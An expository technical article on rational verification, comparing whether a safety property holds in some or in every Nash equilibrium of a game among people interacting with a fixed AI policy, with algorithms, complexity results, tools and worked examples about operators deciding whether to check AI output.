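# Holding in Some Equilibrium or in Every Equilibrium: Which Check Supports a Safety Claim

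## How the two checks are defined and computed

The people who work with an AI system have goals of their own, so whether the system is safe in use can depend on how they choose to behave. A verifier, meaning anyone who tests a safety claim about the system, can model these people as players in a game. The verifier then asks whether a safety property holds when they play a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player would gain by changing only their own. Many such games have several equilibria. The existential check asks whether the property holds in at least one of them, and the universal check asks whether it holds in all of them.

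Both checks use the same kind of model $M$, with players $1,\dots,n$. Each player $i$ chooses a strategy $\sigma_i$, a rule that maps the history so far to the player's next action. The strategies together form a strategy profile $\sigma$. If nothing in the model is random, the profile produces exactly one infinite run $\rho(\sigma)$, the sequence of states that the game passes through. Each player prefers some runs to others. The profile is a Nash equilibrium if no player can get a run they strictly prefer by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. $NE(M)$ is the set of all Nash equilibria of $M$.

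The property under test, $\varphi$, is a statement about runs, usually a formula of Linear Temporal Logic (LTL). LTL adds a few time operators to ordinary logic, mainly $\mathbf{G}$ ("always") and $\mathbf{F}$ ("eventually"). For example, $\mathbf{G}\neg\mathit{crash}$ means that no crash ever happens, and $\mathbf{GF}\,\mathit{check}$ means that checks recur forever. The notation $\rho \models \varphi$ means that the run $\rho$ satisfies $\varphi$.

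Abate, Gutierrez and colleagues, in *Rational Verification*, a survey of the field, set out three decision problems on such a model:

- E-Nash, the existential check: is there a $\sigma \in NE(M)$ with $\rho(\sigma) \models \varphi$?
- A-Nash, the universal check: does $\rho(\sigma) \models \varphi$ hold for all $\sigma \in NE(M)$?
- Non-Emptiness: is $NE(M) \neq \emptyset$?

Ordinary model checking, the standard way to verify software, covers every run the system could produce, including runs that no one would have reason to produce. A property that holds on all runs therefore passes the universal check, and one that fails on all runs fails the existential check. Non-Emptiness needs no algorithm of its own because it is E-Nash with the formula "true" as the property. It is still worth running separately because the universal check passes trivially when there are no equilibria.

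### One algorithm for both

Suppose the universal check for $\varphi$ fails. Then some equilibrium $\sigma$ has a run that does not satisfy $\varphi$. A single run satisfies either $\varphi$ or $\neg\varphi$, so $\rho(\sigma) \models \neg\varphi$, which means that the existential check for $\neg\varphi$ passes with $\sigma$ as its witness. The argument also runs backwards: an equilibrium whose run satisfies $\neg\varphi$ is a counterexample to the universal claim. Hence

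$$\text{A-Nash}(\varphi) \text{ fails} \iff \text{E-Nash}(\neg\varphi) \text{ passes.}$$

A verifier who has a program for the existential check can also use it for the universal one by negating the property and inverting the answer. If the program also builds the equilibrium it finds, a failed universal check produces an equilibrium that violates the property, including what every person does along the run and what each would do if somebody departed from it. The verifier can then show this equilibrium to people who know the workplace and ask whether anyone would really behave that way.

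A second party can also confirm the counterexample without repeating the search. In iterated Boolean games, each player controls some true-or-false variables and chooses their values every round to achieve an LTL goal. Abate and colleagues show that checking whether a given profile is an equilibrium in these games is in PSPACE (solvable with a polynomial amount of memory). Finding an equilibrium is 2EXPTIME-complete, so its worst-case running time is doubly exponential. A pass on the every-equilibrium check produces no comparable object to verify, so anyone relying on it has to trust the search.

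The proof relied on each profile producing a single run. In a game with chance, a profile produces a probability distribution over runs, which changes the dual question. Hyland, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Verification with Quantitative Probabilistic Goals*, define E-Nash for such games as the question whether some equilibrium satisfies $\varphi$ almost surely (with probability 1). They give an example of a two-player game with exactly two equilibria in memoryless strategies, which look only at the current state. Player 1's goal holds with probability 1 in one equilibrium and 1/3 in the other. The goal therefore does not hold almost surely in every equilibrium, yet no equilibrium satisfies its negation almost surely, because the goal's probability is never 0. The correct dual in a game with chance is whether some equilibrium gives $\neg\varphi$ a positive probability, and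 a tool built only for the almost-sure question does not answer that.

### Why the AI system's policy should stay fixed

The definitions above treat every component as a player, including the AI system. This is a poor fit for a safety claim about a particular deployed system. In each equilibrium, the AI system's strategy is a best reply to what the people do, but the deployed policy, the strategy that the system actually follows, came out of training and may not be a best reply to anything. If it isn't, it occurs in no equilibrium, and a pass on the universal check covers many policies but not the deployed one. The existential check can also pass because of an equilibrium in which the AI system uses a policy that nobody has built.

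The alternative is to hold the policy constant and let only the people's responses vary. In *Rational Verification and Checking for Nash and Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Graph Games*, Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard (2023) call the component under test Leader. They call a profile a Leader-fixed equilibrium if no player other than Leader gains by deviating. When Leader is an AI system, this is the AI-fixed equilibrium.

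A small game from the same paper shows that the result can depend on whether the AI system is treated as a player or its policy is fixed. The first player starts at a vertex $a$ and can wait there forever, which gives both players 0, or move to $b$. At $b$ the second player can stay, which gives both 1, or move to $c$, which gives both 0. The property to check is that the second player gets 1. When both are treated as players, the universal check fails because in one equilibrium the first player waits at $a$, since the second player's strategy is to go to $c$. Now suppose the second player is an AI system whose actual policy is to stay at $b$. The first player's only best response is then to move to $b$, so every AI-fixed equilibrium gives the second player 1 and the check passes. The equilibrium that failed the check relied on the second player's threat to go to $c$, which is not part of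 the deployed policy.

Even with a fixed policy, the AI system can adapt to what people do from round to round, because a policy is a function of the history. The model leaves out changes to the function itself, such as when the developer retrains the system in response to how people have been using it. After such a change, the verifier has to check the new policy.

### Building the policy into the game

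Brice and colleagues' product construction turns the AI-fixed question into an ordinary question about all equilibria of a larger game. In their turn-based games, each vertex belongs to one player, who picks the next vertex.

The verifier first writes the policy as a Mealy machine, a finite set of memory states with a transition table. The machine reads the current vertex, moves to a new memory state, and, if it is the AI system's turn, outputs the next vertex. Positions in the product game pair a vertex of the original game with a memory state of the machine, and additional intermediate positions record which transition the machine is taking. People have the same choices as in the original game. The AI system no longer owns any position, because the machine's table now determines its moves, but it keeps its payoff. The property holds on a run if this payoff exceeds a threshold $t$.

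If the table allows more than one transition, it describes a set of policies, and an extra player called Demon picks among them. Demon receives 0 on every run, so he can never gain by deviating, and any pattern of picks is compatible with equilibrium. Brice and colleagues prove that Leader gets more than $t$ in every equilibrium response to every policy in the set if and only if Leader gets more than $t$ in every equilibrium of the product game. The product is only polynomially larger than the game and the machine, so this step adds little computation.

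Demon matters in practice because nobody can write down a large neural network as a small exact table. A verifier can instead write a loose table whose set of policies includes the real one. The universal check stays sound under this approximation, meaning that it never passes a system that violates the property in some equilibrium, because a property that holds for every policy in the set also holds for the real one. The existential check becomes unsound, because in the product game it passes if the property holds for some policy in the set with some equilibrium response. Since Demon is indifferent, the search can pick whichever policy makes the property true, even if it isn't the real one. An existential check therefore needs an exact, deterministic table or a separate run for each policy in the set.

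### Finding the equilibrium runs

The remaining step is to search the equilibria. There are infinitely many strategy profiles, so the search is over runs instead. A run is the outcome of some equilibrium exactly when no player could gain by leaving it at any point, if all the other players then did everything they could to minimize that player's payoff.

The condition is necessary because a player who could secure more by leaving the run would leave, so no equilibrium would produce it. It is also sufficient, because we can build an equilibrium from any run that meets it. Everyone follows the run, and if one player departs, the others switch permanently to strategies that keep that player's payoff as low as possible. The departing player then gets no more than they would have by following the run, so they have no reason to depart. Only departures by one player at a time matter, because Nash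 equilibrium considers no others. The folk theorems, results from the 1950s onward about which outcomes repeated games can sustain, use the same reasoning, and Abate and colleagues note how directly it carries over to verification.

*On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2022) turns the condition into an algorithm for games in which players move simultaneously and each player's payoff is a long-run average. If player $i$ receives $w_0, w_1, w_2, \dots$ along a run, the payoff is the limit of the averages $\frac{1}{n}(w_0 + \dots + w_{n-1})$, or their lower limit if they do not converge. The algorithm has four steps.

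1. For each player $i$ and each state $s$, compute the punishment value $\mathrm{pun}_i(s)$: the highest average that $i$ can get from $s$ when all the others play against $i$. This is a two-sided contest between $i$ and everyone else, for which algorithms exist.
2. Pick a floor $z_i$ for each player from the finite list of that player's punishment values.
3. Delete every joint move from which some player $i$, by changing only their own action, could reach a state with a punishment value above $z_i$.
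4. In the graph that is left, search for a run that eventually repeats itself, pays every player $i$ at least $z_i$, and satisfies the property.

The algorithm repeats steps 2 to 4 for each choice of floors. Step 4 searches for a run that satisfies $\varphi$ in the existential check and $\neg\varphi$ in the universal check. Any run it finds, combined with the punishment strategies from step 1, is a full equilibrium. The third step printed in the paper removes the states whose punishment value is *at most* $z_i$, but the theorem requires the run to stay in those states. The inequality therefore appears to be reversed, so an implementation should follow the paper's theorem rather than its list of steps.

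When the property has a restricted form called GR(1), roughly "if these conditions keep recurring, then those responses keep recurring", the fourth step becomes a linear program. Its variables count how often the run's repeating loop uses each edge of the graph. The constraints are that the loop enters each state as often as it leaves it, that each player's average reaches the floor, and that the loop either contains the required states or avoids the forbidden ones.

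### The OPERATORS game, repeated forever

OPERATORS is a small example game in which two operators each decide whether to check an AI system's output. If both check, each gets a payoff of 4. If neither checks, each gets 3. If only one checks, that operator gets 0 and the other gets 3. The AI system's policy is fixed, so only the two operators are players.

When the operators play the game once with pure strategies, which pick actions with certainty, it has two equilibria, one where both players check and one where neither does. One player checking alone is not an equilibrium, because that player gets 0 and would get 3 by not checking. The property "nobody checks alone" therefore holds in both equilibria and passes the universal check.

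Now suppose the same two operators play this game every round forever and care about their average payoffs. The model needs a starting state and one state for each possible outcome of the last round. The punishment value is 3 for both operators in every state. An operator who never checks gets 3 every round whatever the other does, so the other can't push that average below 3. If the other never checks, an operator can get at most 3 per round, so the other can hold the average down to 3. The only possible pair of floors is therefore (3, 3), and step 3 deletes nothing because no single departure leads to a state worth more than 3. Every run that averages at least 3 for both operators is an equilibrium run.

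It takes one line of algebra to see which runs these are. Let $b$ be the long-run share of rounds in which both check, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ the shares in which operator 1 or operator 2 checks alone. Operator 1's average is

$$4b + 3x_2 + 3(1 - b - x_1 - x_2) = 3 + b - 3x_1,$$

which is at least 3 exactly when $b \ge 3x_1$. Likewise operator 2 needs $b \ge 3x_2$. Joint checks must be at least three times as frequent as each person's lone checks, and there is no other condition.

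Operator 1 can make lone checks in a quarter of all rounds. One lone check is followed by three joint checks, and the cycle repeats. Operator 1's average payoff is $(0+4+4+4)/4 = 3$, and operator 2's is 3.75. If operator 1 skips the lone check, operator 2 permanently stops checking, and operator 1 still averages 3 from then on. If the operators make equally many lone checks, these can fill two fifths of the rounds. Each operator checks alone once, then they make three joint checks, for an average of $(0+3+4+4+4)/5 = 3$ each. "Nobody checks alone" passed the universal check in the one-round game but fails it in the repeated game.

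The set of equilibria is even larger than these frequencies suggest, because a long-run average does not depend on any finite opening. Ten thousand rounds in which nobody checks, followed by joint checks forever, still average 4 for both people, so this is also an equilibrium run. Any finite history can open an equilibrium run if joint checking follows it forever. If a run of the repeated game violates a property of the form "this never happens", it does so within finitely many rounds, and the verifier can extend those rounds into an equilibrium. For such properties, the universal check on repeated OPERATORS therefore gives the same answer as ordinary model checking, and assuming that the operators are rational rules out no violations. The existential check becomes easier to pass because there are many more equilibria to choose from.

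Part of this comes from the averaging, not the repetition. Suppose instead that the operators discount the future, so a payoff one round later counts for a factor $\delta < 1$ as much. Operator 1 will then accept checking alone for the first $k$ rounds, followed by joint checks forever, only if $4\delta^k \ge 3$. At $\delta = 0.9$ that allows at most two lone checks. However, discounting does not rule out an opening in which neither operator checks, since each already gets 3 per round and would get 0 by checking alone. A verifier who models people as maximising long-run averages should at least ask whether those people would really ignore any finite loss.

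### What the checks cost

The complexity of both checks depends mainly on how the model expresses the players' goals. When each goal is an LTL formula, both checks are 2EXPTIME-complete. They are this hard because they include LTL synthesis as a special case, the problem of deciding whether one component can make a formula true whatever its environment does. If one player has the goal $\varphi$ and a second has the goal $\neg\varphi$, an equilibrium whose run satisfies $\varphi$ exists exactly when the first player can force $\varphi$. The existential check therefore solves LTL synthesis, which was already known to be 2EXPTIME-complete.

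The complexity is much lower when the goals are long-run averages. Gutierrez and colleagues show that E-Nash for an LTL property is then PSPACE-complete, the same class as ordinary LTL model checking, so considering only equilibria does not put the problem in a harder complexity class. For a GR(1) property the problem is NP-complete, which means it is hard in the worst case but a proposed solution can be checked quickly.

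Brice and colleagues show that the AI-fixed universal check is coNP-complete in parity games, where each person wins or loses depending on which states recur forever, and in mean-payoff games. If a check in coNP fails, the failure is quick to confirm once someone has found it. In both classes of game, checking whether a given finite-state profile is an equilibrium takes only polynomial time. In *As Soon as Possible but Rationally*, Bruyère and Raskin (2024) find that the universal check is also coNP-complete when each person wants to reach a target at the lowest cost, whether the machine that describes the system fixes one policy or allows many.

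In an energy game, a player wins by never letting a running total, such as money or fuel, drop below zero. Brice and colleagues prove that the universal check is undecidable for these games, meaning that no algorithm answers correctly on every input. Their proof uses the players' totals as the counters of a simple computer and arranges the payoffs so that any error in the simulated computation gives some player a profitable deviation. The equilibrium runs are then the correct computations, so an algorithm for the check would solve the halting problem. This result is awkward for an overseer with a hard budget, because an energy game is the natural way to model such a budget.

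Chance has a similar effect. Hyland and colleagues show that E-Nash is undecidable in turn-based games with three players who each maximise the probability of an LTL goal. It becomes decidable, in PSPACE, if all players are limited to memoryless strategies or to a bounded number of memory states. But this limit changes the set of equilibria, so a result computed under it may not hold for players with more memory. In their two-player example, a modest amount of memory adds a third equilibrium, in which both players reach their goals with probability 1/3.

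| What people want | Property | Check | Complexity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL goals (iterated Boolean games) | LTL | both | 2EXPTIME-complete | Abate and colleagues |
| Long-run average, simultaneous moves | LTL | existential | PSPACE-complete | Gutierrez and colleagues, 2022 |
| Long-run average, simultaneous moves | GR(1) | existential | NP-complete | Gutierrez and colleagues, 2022 |
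| Parity goals or long-run average, turn-based | payoff threshold | universal, AI-fixed | coNP-complete | Brice and colleagues |
| Cheapest route to a target | cost threshold | universal, AI-fixed | coNP-complete | Bruyère and Raskin |
| Energy never below zero | payoff threshold | universal, AI-fixed | undecidable | Brice and colleagues |
| Discounted sum | payoff threshold | universal, AI-fixed | decidability open | Brice and colleagues |
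| Highest probability of an LTL goal | LTL, almost surely | existential | undecidable; PSPACE with bounded memory | Hyland and colleagues |

Brice's doctoral thesis, *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2024–2025), studies a close relative of the existential check, the question whether some equilibrium gives every player a payoff within a stated interval. When players may randomise and each maximises expected payoff, this question is undecidable, even if all rewards come at the end of the game. Brice avoids this undecidability by replacing expected payoff with a measure that reflects players' attitudes to risk. If all players are extremely risk-averse or extremely risk-seeking, the question becomes NP-complete. Extreme risk aversion means caring only about the worst outcome, which is a crude model of a human overseer, though perhaps not an absurd one in some safety roles.

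### Tools

*Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2020) describes EVE, the Equilibrium Verification Environment, which is the tool closest to the definitions in this section. The user writes each player as a module in a small programming language. A module lists the variables that the player controls and a set of guarded commands, each with a condition and an update that the player may choose when the condition holds. The user also gives one LTL goal per player and one LTL formula for the property to check. EVE reports whether the game has a Nash equilibrium and whether the property holds in some or in every equilibrium, and it can construct the equilibrium strategies.

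EVE follows the same plan as the algorithm for averages, adapted to goals that a player either achieves or misses. It translates every goal into an automaton and runs the automata alongside the game, which gives a parity game with the same equilibria. For each possible set of winners, it finds the positions from which the other players can keep each loser from winning, and it deletes the moves that would let a loser leave those positions. It then checks whether the remaining graph contains a run on which all the supposed winners win. Translating the goals makes the game doubly exponential in size.

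The developers illustrate the tool with two robots on a four-by-four grid with obstacles. Each robot tries to reach the opposite corner and must move at every step. In one layout, only one robot has a pair of free squares where it can move back and forth until the other has passed, and no equilibrium gets both robots to their corners without a collision. In a second layout, both robots have such squares, and a safe equilibrium exists. Even on a grid this small, a few obstacles change the result, which suggests that intuition is little help with larger models.

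EVE has no special setting for AI-fixed equilibria, but a verifier can model them by writing the AI system's policy as a module with exactly one enabled command in each state and a goal that is always true. The AI system then cannot deviate, so the equilibria are those among the people. EVE assumes that everyone observes everything and that strategies are deterministic. Two models that behave alike step by step have the same equilibria, so rewriting a model in a way that preserves this behaviour cannot change the verdict.

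Gutierrez and colleagues report that, in experiments, EVE's speed compares favourably with that of the other tools that support rational verification. However, they developed EVE themselves, and there are few other tools to compare it with. Because the worst-case running time is doubly exponential, good times on small models are weak evidence about large ones.

PRISM-games is the main tool for games with chance. According to Abate and colleagues, a user can ask whether two players or coalitions can coordinate so that their probabilities of achieving their goals add up to at least a given number, and the tool evaluates equilibria that maximise total welfare. This is an existential check with a built-in rule for selecting equilibria. A good score shows what the players could achieve if they settled on the best equilibrium for the group, but it does not measure how bad the worst equilibrium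 is.

### Whether cost favours either check

In games without chance, neither check is mostly harder to compute than the other. By the duality, a universal check is an existential check on the negated property with the answer reversed, and negating an LTL formula adds only one symbol. If a problem is in 2EXPTIME or PSPACE, so is its complement, so the two checks have the same complexity in those rows of the table. In the lower rows, the existential question is typically in NP and the universal one in coNP, the class of problems whose complements are in NP. Bruyère and Raskin's results fit this pattern. Their universal check is coNP-complete, and the cooperative problem, in which the algorithm may choose both the system's policy and an equilibrium response to it, is NP-complete.

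A search can stop at the first equilibrium that settles the check, so the existential check may pass early and the universal check may fail early. The universal check passes only after the search has ruled out every possible counterexample, and a pass is usually what the verifier of a safety claim hopes for. A verifier running the universal check on a fixed computing budget should expect to see failures sooner than passes, and should not count a run that timed out as a pass.

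Where no complete algorithm is available, the type of payoff determines whether a program can eventually detect every failure of the universal check or confirm every pass. In energy games, a program can search finite-state profiles one by one and will eventually find a bad equilibrium if one exists, but it cannot in general confirm that none exists. In discounted-sum games, a program can eventually confirm every true universal pass, because a payoff that falls short of a threshold already shows in a finite part of the run, but no known method is sure to detect every failure.

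## What it proves when the property holds in one equilibrium

Suppose the safety property for one round of OPERATORS is that at least one operator checks the AI system's output, because a harmful output gets through if nobody does. The existential check passes because there is an equilibrium in which both operators check. But there is also an equilibrium in which neither does, and a harmful output then gets through. The verifier cannot infer from the pass which of the two equilibria the operators will play.

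The existential check is therefore unsound if the verifier assumes only that people play some Nash equilibrium. It would be sound if they were certain to play the equilibrium the search found, but the check doesn't show that they will.

Passing the existential check proves that, given the AI system's policy, people can behave in a way that satisfies the property, and that once they all do, no one gains by changing their behaviour alone. Failing is more conclusive, because if no equilibrium satisfies the property, no instruction or training can make safe behaviour stable among people with those preferences. The designers then have to change either the incentives or the system. This makes the check a reasonable first screen for a design.

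An equilibrium is stable only in the weak sense that no player gains by deviating alone. Kupferman, Perelli and Vardi (2016), in *Synthesis with rational environments*, describe two stronger kinds of stability. A profile is $h$-resilient if no group of up to $h$ players can raise any member's payoff by deviating together. It is $t$-immune if the remaining players lose nothing when up to $t$ players deviate. When both operators check, the profile is 2-resilient, because 4 is the most that anyone can get, but it is not 1-immune, because if one operator fails to check, the other's payoff falls from 4 to 0. When neither checks, which is the unsafe equilibrium, the profile is 1-immune, because an operator who doesn't check gets 3 whatever the other does, but it is not 2-resilient, because both would get 4 if they switched together.

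### When the system can propose an equilibrium

The best case for relying on a single good equilibrium comes from synthesis, the automatic construction of a system from its specification. In ordinary LTL synthesis, the environment may do anything. *Rational Synthesis* (Fisman, Kupferman and Lustig, 2009) replaces that environment with agents that have their own goals. Its algorithm outputs a strategy for the system and a suggested strategy for each agent. The resulting run must satisfy the specification, and the suggested strategies must form an equilibrium among the agents when the system's strategy is fixed. Later authors call this cooperative rational synthesis. If the AI system already has a policy, the problem reduces to the existential check on AI-fixed equilibria.

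The suggestion makes the approach plausible. Fisman and colleagues give the example of a protocol standard published by a known authority such as the IEEE, the engineering association. A programmer who implements the standard expects the program to interact with others that also implement it. If the standard is a Nash equilibrium, nobody has a reason to write a program that departs from it. An employer who gives both operators in OPERATORS a written procedure under which both should check is in a similar position, because neither operator gains by being the only one to ignore it.

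A proposal should also avoid threats that nobody would carry out. Fisman and colleagues illustrate this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts the division or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. In one Nash equilibrium, the proposer demands everything and the responder rejects every division. Yet if the proposer offered the responder something, the responder would lose by rejecting it. A verifier can exclude equilibria that rely on such threats by requiring subgame perfection, meaning that the profile must remain a Nash equilibrium after every possible history. Fisman and colleagues prove that the synthesis problem is 2EXPTIME-complete for both Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria. Requiring subgame perfection doesn't help in one round of OPERATORS, where the operators choose simultaneously and both equilibria are subgame-perfect.

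### The agents may play another equilibrium

Kupferman and colleagues call the cooperative setting "too optimistic" for many situations, because rational agents may follow a different strategy that is just as good for them, and there may be no way to suggest a strategy to them. Koide, Takata and Seki also expect that real systems will rarely be able to make such suggestions (*Non-Cooperative Rational Synthesis Problem for Probabilistic Strategies*, 2024). Condurache, Oualhadj and Troquard point out that the specification holds only as long as the agents agree on the chosen equilibrium, since they can also play one that violates the specification (*The complexity of rational synthesis for concurrent games*, 2017).

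Non-cooperative synthesis therefore looks for a system strategy that satisfies the specification in every equilibrium among the agents. With $\sigma_0$ for the system's strategy and $NE(M,\sigma_0)$ for the equilibria among the others once it is fixed, the two problems are

$$\text{cooperative:}\quad \exists \sigma_0\, \exists \sigma_1 \cdots \exists \sigma_n\;\big(\sigma \in NE(M,\sigma_0) \,\wedge\, \rho(\sigma) \models \varphi\big)$$

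$$\text{non-cooperative:}\quad \exists \sigma_0\, \forall \sigma_1 \cdots \forall \sigma_n\;\big(\sigma \in NE(M,\sigma_0) \,\rightarrow\, \rho(\sigma) \models \varphi\big).$$

If the system's policy is already given, the quantifier over $\sigma_0$ disappears and these become the existential and universal AI-fixed checks.

In a file-sharing network, a specification can hold in one equilibrium and fail in another. In the version by Kupferman and colleagues, two users each want to download infinitely often. The system lets a user download only if the other uploaded in the previous step, and its specification also requires both users to upload infinitely often. The system can suggest tit-for-tat, where each user uploads at the first step and from then on uploads only if the other does. This is an equilibrium and satisfies the specification. It is also an equilibrium for both users never to upload,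 because a user who started uploading alone would help the other but would still have nothing to download. Both users prefer the first equilibrium, as both operators do in OPERATORS, but the definition of Nash equilibrium doesn't rule out the second.

The problem here needs at least two users, because a single user facing a fixed system has nobody to coordinate with. Fisman and colleagues had used a similar network in which the system itself is one of the two peers and plays tit-for-tat. The single user can download infinitely often only by uploading infinitely often, so every best response also satisfies the system's objective.

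Ties can also make a property hold in one equilibrium and fail in another, even when agents don't need to coordinate. In another example by Kupferman and colleagues, one agent controls both $p$ and $q$ and is satisfied if either eventually happens, while the specification requires $p$. "Eventually do $p$" is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best for the agent whatever the others do. But "eventually do $q$ and never $p$" is also dominant, and it violates the specification. An agent may therefore choose an unsafe strategy that leaves it no better off, because it is no worse off either.

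### Assumptions that would close the gap

If the game has only one equilibrium, the existential and universal checks agree. OPERATORS has two equilibria in pure strategies and a third in mixed strategies, which pick actions at random with fixed probabilities. In the mixed equilibrium, each operator checks with probability 3/4, and neither checks in one round out of 16 on average. The employer could make the equilibrium unique by raising the payoff for checking alone from 0 to 3.5, because checking would then be better whatever the other operator did. Raising the payoff for just one operator would also be enough, because that operator would always check and the other's best reply would be to check too.

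The equilibrium is no longer unique when the game is repeated. Suppose both operators have the higher payoff, play forever and care about their long-run averages. The punishment value is now 3.5, which is what an operator can get by always checking while the other never does. If the operators alternate between rounds in which both check and rounds in which neither does, each averages $(4+3)/2 = 3.5$. If one of them breaks the pattern, the other never checks again, and the one who deviated can still average no more than 3.5. The pattern is therefore an equilibrium, and half of all outputs go unchecked in it. A verifier who relies on uniqueness has to prove it in the model of the actual workplace, which is at least as demanding as a universal pass, since a universal pass requires only that every equilibrium satisfy the property.

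A binding rule closes the gap if it removes the option of not checking. If the software releases an output only after both operators have signed off on a genuine check, neither has a choice and ordinary model checking is enough. Binding one operator also works in the one-round game, since the other then prefers to check. Most workplace rules, however, only penalize not checking. Let $F$ be the expected penalty, that is, the fine times the probability of detection. When neither checks, each operator gets $3-F$, and an operator who switched to checking alone would get 0. The unsafe equilibrium therefore remains whenever $F \le 3$. A fine of 5 with a one-in-two chance of detection gives $F = 2.5$, which makes checking together more attractive than before but leaves "neither checks" as an equilibrium. The verifier should therefore add the penalty to the model and run the universal check again.

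The IEEE example depends on the assumption that everyone knows about the proposal and trusts it. Suppose a supervisor announces that both operators should check, and operator 1 believes that operator 2 will comply with probability $p$. Checking is worth $4p$ to operator 1 and not checking is worth 3, so the announcement works only if it raises $p$ above 3/4. Operator 2 has to be equally confident about operator 1. Each operator therefore has to receive the message and also expect the other to act on it.

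In larger teams, each operator needs more confidence in each colleague to be willing to check. Suppose a team has four operators, and checking pays 4 if all four check and 0 otherwise, while not checking still pays 3. If an operator thinks each of the three colleagues will comply with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the probability that all three comply is $0.9^3 = 0.729$. Checking is then worth about 2.92, which is less than 3, so the operator ignores the proposal to check despite thinking each colleague is 90% likely to follow it. Experiments can help answer how much confidence an announcement creates, but the existential check cannot.

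### Reporting the equilibrium with the highest total payoff

The equilibrium query in PRISM-games also reports the best case, which is the highest total payoff that any subgame-perfect equilibrium gives. *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2020), which added this query, illustrates it with a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating gives a high payoff only if the others cooperate too. In this version, one player faces a coalition of two, and there are three equilibria. Nobody cooperates in the first, which has payoffs of 2 and 4. The second is mixed and has the same payoffs. Everyone cooperates in the third, which has payoffs of 6 and 9. The query reports a total of 15, while the worst equilibrium gives 6. A requirement that the total be at least 10 would therefore pass even though two of the three equilibria miss it. In one-round OPERATORS,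 the reported total would be 8, compared with 6 when neither operator checks.

For a single round, getting the lower number takes little extra work. Kwiatkowska and colleagues compute the payoffs of all the equilibria before picking the best, so a modified tool could also report the worst. In a game with many states, the algorithm works backwards and selects an equilibrium at each step. Selecting the one with the lowest total instead would give a useful warning but might miss the worst equilibrium overall, because the values carried back affect which profiles are equilibria earlier in the game.

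The tool's "min" query treats the payoffs as costs that the players want to keep low, and finds the equilibrium with the lowest total cost. This isn't the worst equilibrium for players who want high payoffs. In the stag hunt, the query returns a total of 2, from a profile that isn't an equilibrium for such players. A user who took that 2 as the worst case would have the wrong total and the wrong behaviour.

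Total payoff is also a poor guide to safety when the harm falls on outsiders. It counts only the players' payoffs, so the equilibrium with the highest total could be the unsafe one if the operators bear little of the damage. Several equilibria may also tie for the highest total. In a wireless example by Kwiatkowska and colleagues, two users each have enough energy for one transmission, and sending at the same time risks interference. There are two best equilibria, one in which user 1 waits and one in which user 2 waits, and both messages are certain to get through in either. The users still need some way to settle who waits.

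The same group extended the tool to any number of coalitions in *Multi-player Equilibria Verification for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2020) and still selected equilibria by total payoff. The extension matters for a team of operators because, with only two coalitions, a verifier would have to model several people as one player, which assumes that they coordinate perfectly.

### Ties in Stackelberg games

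In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes it and responds. An AI system with a fixed policy and one person who reacts to it fit this description. There is no second person to coordinate with, but the follower may have several best responses that are very different for the leader. A strong Stackelberg equilibrium assumes that an indifferent follower picks the one the leader likes best. A weak one assumes the opposite. If $BR(x)$ is the set of best responses to the commitment $x$ and $u_L$ is the leader's payoff, the optimistic and pessimistic values are

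$$H = \max_x \max_{y \in BR(x)} u_L(x,y), \qquad L = \sup_x \min_{y \in BR(x)} u_L(x,y).$$

Such ties are common because optimisation produces them. Suppose a monitoring tool mixes known faulty outputs in with real ones to keep an operator attentive. Checking an output lowers the operator's payoff by 1, and catching a planted fault raises it by 10, so if a share $p$ of the outputs are planted, checking is worth $10p - 1$. The designer gains 20 if the operator checks and loses $10p$ from planting the faults. The designer therefore wants the smallest $p$ at which the operator is willing to check, which is 0.1, where the operator is indifferent. The strong Stackelberg solution assumes that the operator checks, which gives the designer a payoff of 19. If the operator doesn't check, the designer's payoff is $-1$.

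The designer can fix this by setting $p$ to 0.11, which makes checking strictly better and still gives the designer 18.9. The standard defence of the optimistic convention is that a tiny adjustment like this makes the favourable response the only best one. But a pessimistic equilibrium may not exist, as in this example. Any $p$ above 0.1 works, but the designer always does better with one closer to 0.1, and 0.1 itself fails, so there is no best choice. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026) proves that in a class of games with risk-sensitive players, an optimistic equilibrium always exists and a pessimistic one need not, but adds that existence alone doesn't justify assuming that ties are broken favourably.

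The adjustment isn't always available. *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (Guo, Gan and colleagues, 2018) studies defenders who assign guards or patrols at random and attackers who observe the probabilities. In one example, the defender has a single patrol, four possible schedules and four targets. The strong Stackelberg solution uses three schedules with probability 1/3 each and gives the defender $-1/3$ if the attacker picks the second target. Because each schedule covers a fixed set of targets, no small change to the probabilities makes the second target the attacker's only best choice. Near this strategy, the best result the defender can induce approaches $-2/3$, so the value under the worst tie-break is $-2/3$ or lower. Splitting the patrol between the first and fourth schedules instead gets the defender arbitrarily close to $-1/2$. The optimistic calculation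 therefore overstates the defender's payoff and selects the wrong strategy.

Guo and colleagues note that deployed systems have used the strong Stackelberg idea, including ARMOR at Los Angeles airport and IRIS for the US Federal Air Marshal Service. They warn that an inflated number could lead an agency to buy too few patrols or the wrong kind.

However, von Stengel and Zamir proved that $H = L$ in almost all finite games without such constraints. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) compares the optimistic value with the value of solutions designed to be robust to ties, using randomly generated games. With the follower's payoffs between $-1$ and 1, the robust solutions kept on average the full optimistic value for a robustness margin of up to 0.001, about 97% of it at 0.01, and between 61% and 79% at 0.1, depending on the setting. A leader who can adjust the commitment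 freely usually loses little by avoiding exact ties, but can lose much more if the follower is careless about larger payoff differences.

But $H = L$ describes what a leader could achieve by choosing well, whereas a verifier has to judge the policy the leader actually chose. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) considers games in which the follower's payoffs are fixed and the leader's are drawn at random from a continuous distribution. It shows that, with probability 1, there is a single optimal commitment, and if that commitment is randomised, the follower has another best response that leaves the leader worse off. The planted-fault policy at $p = 0.1$ is an example. The loss is also unlikely to be negligible. When the leader's payoffs are uniform between $-W$ and $W$, the probability that the optimal commitment is randomised and the leader loses at most $\Delta$ is of order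 $\Delta/W$ for large $W$.

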